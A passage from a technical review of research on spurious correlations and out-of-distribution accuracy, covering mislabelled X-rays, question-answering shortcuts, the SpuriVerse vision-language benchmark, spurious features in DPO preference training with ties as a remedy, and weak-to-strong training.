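Mislabelled examples are a more serious alternative. A better model is more likely to recognise what an image really shows, so if the label is wrong, the better model is more likely to lose the point. In a task with two classes, a model that is right on a share *p* of correctly labelled examples scores 1 − *p* on mislabelled ones. Its accuracy on a subset with a share *e* of wrong labels is

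*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

which falls as *p* rises only if more than half of the labels are wrong. For the 55,000 X-rays, this would mean that at least 38% of the full set had wrong labels, which is hard to believe.

But this calculation assumes that the models differ equally on all the correctly labelled images, and the search can choose ones on which they hardly differ. If 10% of the selected X-rays have wrong labels and all models do equally well on the other 90%, accuracy on the subset falls by two points as *p* rises from 70% to 90%. With 55,000 images, chance error in a model's accuracy is only about 0.2 points, so the correlation could still be close to −1. This would require about 8% of the full set to have wrong labels, which is plausible for labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports.

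A correlation does not show how steep a decline is, and for a subset this large the decline is probably shallow. If accuracy on the full set rises by 10 points from the weakest model to the strongest while accuracy on the selected 77% falls by 5, accuracy on the remaining 23% must rise by about 60 points. A drop of a point or two on the selected images would fit the overall trend much more easily, and would be much less worrying for a hospital.

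Salaudeen and colleagues included the most misclassified examples as a baseline to avoid confusing spurious correlations with difficulty or wrong labels. This baseline is less decisive than it seems. For the 1,000 most misclassified X-rays the correlation is exactly zero, presumably because every model got every image wrong, so their accuracies did not differ. Mislabelled images would be the next most misclassified, since weak models sometimes give the wrong answer that matches the label. The correlation is −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 most misclassified images from one Camelyon17 hospital. Either wrong labels or spurious features could produce these negative correlations.

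Vision-language models, which learn from images and captions and can attempt these tasks without further training, provide better evidence against mislabelling. Their accuracy on the ID data correlated positively with their accuracy on the selected examples, from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17. Wrong labels should lower the accuracy of better models of any kind, whereas a spurious feature learned from the training hospitals should lower the accuracy only of models trained there. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this does not show that vision-language models are robust, since both sets of images are new to them. They also note that the models may have been trained on these public datasets and could have learned some of the wrong labels too.

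The selected X-rays also differ from the full set in the mix of patients' sex and race, and in how often they show devices such as tubes or certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. Any of these differences could be connected with a spurious feature, but labels may also be less reliable for some conditions than for others. For the photograph datasets, language models generated inconsistent descriptions of the selected images. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their preprint that accuracy on the line "is often" an artifact of aggregation, but in their published abstract they write more cautiously that it "can be".

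Two more experiments would help separate the explanations. Radiologists could relabel a random sample of the selected X-rays without seeing the original labels, to estimate what share of those labels are wrong. Researchers could also edit the tubes out of the selected images and test the same models again. If the models with the highest ID accuracy changed their answers most and became more accurate, the negative correlation would be evidence for claim (a) as well as a reason to distrust ID accuracy.

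## Evidence from language and vision-language models

Štefánik and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of claim (a), that models that rely less on spurious features have higher OOD accuracy. They measured both reliance and accuracy in the same ten question-answering models. Models that relied less on spurious features tended to be more accurate on three of five OOD datasets, but ID accuracy explains most of that pattern.

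### Five shortcuts in question answering

All ten models learned from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase from an accompanying passage. Earlier research had found five shortcuts that such models use:

- **Question-word distance:** choose a phrase close to words from the question.
- **Entity match:** choose the first item of the right type, such as the first person named after a "who" question.
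- **Keyword match:** choose a phrase connected with rare words from the question.
- **Shared words:** choose a phrase that repeats words from the question.
- **Answer length:** choose a phrase of a typical length.

Reliance is again the relative drop in accuracy on SQuAD questions that a shortcut can't solve. Averaged over the five shortcuts, the drop ranged from 3.6% to 7.2% across models.

The table uses Kendall's τ to show how well the models' ranking by accuracy on each dataset agrees with their ranking by reliance on the shortcut. A positive value means that more accurate models relied less on it.

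| Accuracy measured on | Average of five shortcuts | Question-word distance | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.47 |

With ten models, chance alone gives a τ beyond ±0.5 about one time in twenty. TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA therefore support claim (a), while SearchQA and NaturalQuestions show no clear relation. But accuracy on SQuAD itself tracks reliance almost as well as the best OOD dataset. The difference between 0.81 and 0.70 amounts to two or three of the 45 possible pairs of models. (Another table in the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA.)

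In the published scores, average reliance on spurious features has a Pearson correlation of −0.85 with average accuracy on the five OOD datasets, but it correlates even more strongly with ID accuracy, at −0.94. Holding ID accuracy constant, the partial correlation between reliance and OOD accuracy is only −0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.76 to 0.54, and for TriviaQA alone it is slightly positive. These data therefore don't show whether, among models with equal ID accuracy, those that rely less on spurious features do better on new datasets. Part of the −0.94 may also come from the measure itself, because the reliance score and ID accuracy use the same SQuAD questions.

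The choice of OOD dataset matters most when picking the best model. T5-Large came first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average drop was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for a version of ELECTRA-Large, the model least reliant on spurious features.

Results may be weak on some datasets because the shortcuts work there too. If a shortcut works equally well in two datasets, a model loses nothing by using it in both. Štefánik and colleagues trained the same network separately on each dataset and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts. The average drop was 3.2% after training on SQuAD, but 15.3% after TriviaQA and 16.2% after SearchQA. Shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because ranking models by reliance worked best on TriviaQA. The larger drop after training on TriviaQA may also partly reflect harder questions, since SQuAD is a new dataset for that network. Štefánik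 and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions hides differences in reliance.

### One OOD test as a guide to another

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* studies models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of its test sets, HANS, tests whether models use the shortcut of answering "yes" when the two sentences share many words. The other test sets come from different sources, and not all of them were designed to test for this shortcut.

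The largest OPT model in the study, fine-tuned on 128 examples from MNLI, scored 87% on SNLI, a similar dataset. It scored only 59% on HANS and 49% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. A model can therefore score well on one new dataset while relying heavily on a shortcut that another dataset exposes.

The study also followed each model through fine-tuning. After adjustment for ID accuracy, the correlation between scores on two OOD test sets was positive for some models and negative for others, even for the same pair of test sets. It did not grow stronger in larger models. Models that improved on HANS during fine-tuning therefore did not reliably improve on other test sets. However, many HANS scores were close to chance, and the high noise in such scores weakens correlations. HANS accuracy also depends on general skill, so it is only a rough measure of reliance on spurious features.

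### Misleading features in ordinary photographs

Vision-language models answer questions about images. They learn from such large and varied data that nobody can list the spurious features in advance, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts from a model's mistakes. Its benchmark, SpuriVerse, took five steps to build:

1. Ask GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and keep the 11,225 that it gets wrong.
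2. Ask GPT-4o which errors a spurious feature could explain, then have people check its 1,717 suggestions. They accepted 194.
3. Write two descriptions of a scene for each question, one with the suspected feature and one without it. The correct answer is the same for both.
4. Generate ten images from each description.
5. Keep the question if the feature lowers accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models.

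This left 124 cases. In one type, a model shown a person walking with ski poles answers that the person is skiing.

The researchers tested 15 models, the newest from 2025. The models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, but 15% to 38% on the 124 original photographs. The scores on the photographs were below the 41% expected from guessing because the misleading feature suggests a particular wrong answer. The photographs were selected using GPT-4o's errors, so its low score follows from the design. The generated images with misleading features are a fairer comparison, and the models scored 23% to 51% on them.

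Across the 15 models, accuracy on ordinary questions correlates at 0.79 with accuracy on the generated images. The correlation is only 0.35 on the original photographs when GPT-4o is left out, with an interval that includes zero. Neither correlation tests claim (a) properly, because accuracy on misleading images reflects general skill as well as reliance on the spurious feature. The difference in accuracy between paired images with and without the feature would measure reliance better.

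The benchmark gives clearer evidence on claim (b), that making a given model rely less on spurious features raises its OOD accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned two models on some of the 124 cases and tested them on the rest, so none of the spurious correlations in the test appeared in the fine-tuning data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen misleading photographs | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen misleading photographs | Qwen, ordinary questions |
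|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original misleading photographs | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning on generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen misleading photographs but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. This trade-off grew as the researchers replaced ordinary training examples with more varied misleading ones. Given the figures in the table, the fine-tuning raises overall accuracy only if misleading features affect more than about 30% of questions for Llama or 24% for Qwen. People confirmed only 194 errors caused by misleading features in the 55,911 original questions. That count omits misleading features that did not lead GPT-4o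 to a wrong answer, but the true share of affected questions is probably still far below 24%.

The researchers infer that the models depend on shortcuts for some of their ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning may instead have taught the models to avoid the most obvious answer, which is wrong in the misleading cases but usually right elsewhere. Testing the fine-tuned models on the paired images without the misleading feature would help distinguish these explanations, since the correct answer there should be obvious.

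Changing the prompt produced a smaller trade-off. Telling GPT-4o to look for spurious features and avoid relying on them raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16% to 42% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only two points. Llama and Qwen gained about 14 points each on the photographs, with almost no loss or a small gain on ordinary questions. Relying less on spurious features therefore does not have to produce the trade-off in the table, although the prompted models still scored at most 52%.

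### Which feature a language model learns

In August 2026, a small team posted informal experiments on what a language model learns when two features predict the label equally well. For example, they trained a classifier to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, then tested it on English code and Spanish prose. The classifier sorted the new texts by language. The team could build 663 pairs from 37 text features, and they trained on each pair in both directions, for a total of 1,326 comparisons.

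The team gave each feature a strength, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicts how firmly the classifier follows the stronger feature. When a pair was left out of the calculation, the strengths still correctly predicted which of its two features the classifier would follow 92% of the time for a fine-tuned model and 97% for a probe. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, although harmful advice was relatively stronger in a larger model. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn some other property that lies share in its training data.

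Adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, with the label set by the intended feature, corrected the classifier on the other missing combination in 69% of cases. This usually failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger. The experiments show which feature the classifier follows, but not whether models that rely less on the unwanted feature are more accurate, because they don't compare reliance and accuracy across a range of models. AI tools did much of the work, nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the team estimates a more than 50% chance that at least one conclusion is wrong.

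The size of a network can also determine which feature it learns. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial tasks with a planted shortcut. When the shortcut agreed with the label in at least 70% of training examples, one-layer networks scored 90% to 100% on examples where it gave the right label and 1% to 20% where it gave the wrong one, even after 15,000 passes through the data. Two-layer networks, by contrast, generalised better as the shortcut agreed with the label more often in training. A stronger spurious correlation in the training data therefore does not always make a model generalise worse.

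### Spurious features in preference training

Developers often fine-tune a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. If the preferred responses also tend to be longer or more flattering, the model may learn to write longer or more flattering responses instead of better ones.

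Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse when this happens. In their model, a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Let *c* be the preferred response's advantage in a core feature, such as quality, and *s* its advantage in a spurious one, such as length. With one feature of each kind, DPO moves the weight on the spurious feature by

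(2/β) · (E[*c*²]·E[*s*] − E[*cs*]·E[*c*]) / (E[*c*²]·E[*s*²] − E[*cs*]²)

where β controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. Moya and colleagues prove that this weight is "generically" non-zero if preferred responses have more of the spurious feature on average, or if the two features are correlated. The result assumes that differences in score stay small and that neither feature is an exact multiple of the other. They also assume that people's preferences would not change if only the spurious feature changed.

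This holds only generically, and one exception is quite natural. Suppose better responses tend to be longer, so that *s* = *kc* plus unrelated noise with mean zero. Then E[*s*] = *k*E[*c*] and E[*cs*] = *k*E[*c*²], so the two products in the numerator cancel and the weight is zero. The model already has quality as a feature, and length adds no further information. The same holds with many features if preferences follow the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring a response depends on its advantage in true value. DPO is then a correctly specified logistic regression, so with unlimited data it recovers the true weights, including the zeros for spurious features.

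A non-zero weight therefore requires the spurious feature to carry some information about the preference that the core features don't. This can happen if annotators reward length itself, which would violate the assumption about preferences, or if the model judges quality imperfectly. It can also result from how developers create the pairs. If one model writes all the preferred responses, its style identifies them regardless of quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares preference data from a single pair of models with data from a larger pool. Training went very differently on the two kinds of data, even with the prompts and the difference in quality held fixed. The paper attributes this to extra signals in the single-pair data.

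More data from the same source will not remove a spurious weight that a model has already learned. Moya and colleagues split the loss of performance in a new environment into an estimation error, which shrinks with more data, and a shift error, which does not. The spurious weight does no harm if the preferred responses' average advantage in the spurious feature stays the same, and the shift can help if that advantage grows.

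To remedy this, they add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and choose the "preferred" response in each pair at random. A model that favours longer responses is wrong on half of these pairs, and its loss rises more on that half than it falls on the other, so training shrinks its weight on length. Ties do not directly affect the weight on quality, because both responses have the same quality.

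Moya and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model that chose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, while details such as lobby size only correlated with the better choice. The table shows how often the model chose correctly.

| Training | Correlation as in training (%) | Correlation removed (%) | Correlation reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
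| DPO with ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

Ties reduced the drop under a reversed correlation from 28 points to 6 without lowering ID accuracy. In a simpler neural network, ties raised accuracy under a reversed correlation from about 25% to 70%. They also reduced the accuracy gap between cases where the spurious features were helpful and cases where they were misleading from about 0.7 to 0.45. Both results support claim (b), but the conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the spurious features and could choose ties that differed strongly in them. Real preference data mix many features, and finding suitable ties at scale remains an open problem.

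Two later papers build on this analysis. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses the same model of core and spurious features to study which ties to train on. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels ties against the favoured style instead of at random, with a weight that makes the average advantage in style zero at the start of training. This removes the initial push towards the style, but the developer must know which style to correct for.

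### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker "teacher" model learns from labelled data and then labels new examples for a stronger "student", which often becomes more accurate than the teacher. In *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2026) study when the student still outperforms the teacher if most of the data share a spurious correlation. Researchers first developed the method with language models in mind, but these experiments use image networks.

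The answer depends on the minority share, the fraction of examples in which the spurious feature is misleading. Let ℓ be this share in the teacher's labelled data, *u* in the student's unlabelled data and *t* at test. The theory covers linear regression on features from pre-trained networks. If the two networks represent the groups in unrelated ways and unlabelled data are plentiful, their errors are proportional to

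teacher: *p* + *D*(*t* − ℓ)²

student: 1 + *D*(*u* − ℓ)²

Here *p*, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the teacher's representation of the groups is, and *D* measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. For example, if *p* = 2, *D* = 20, and the minority share is 40% in the teacher's data and 50% at test, the teacher's error is 2.2.

| Minority share in the student's data (%) | Student's error |
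|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.2 |

The student does best here when its data have the same minority share as the teacher's. Balanced data are slightly worse, even though the test data are balanced. With a 10% minority share, the student does worse than its teacher, however much unlabelled data it has.

Liu and colleagues found the same tendency with ten pairs of networks on four image datasets, including Waterbirds. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the student's average advantage over the teacher in 36 of 40 cases. When the teacher had learned from the original, unbalanced data, balancing the student's data reduced that advantage in 32 of 40 cases. This is probably because a teacher trained on unbalanced data makes most of its mistakes on minority examples, so adding more of those examples gives the student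 more wrong labels.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that penalises disagreement with the teacher's labels less heavily. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, and on Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21% in relative terms. When the teacher was unbalanced, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, so the student improved on minority cases after retraining on fewer of them. Group DRO and DFR instead give minority examples more influence, but they use correct labels. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much their students relied on backgrounds, so the gains could come from cleaner labels as well as from lower reliance.
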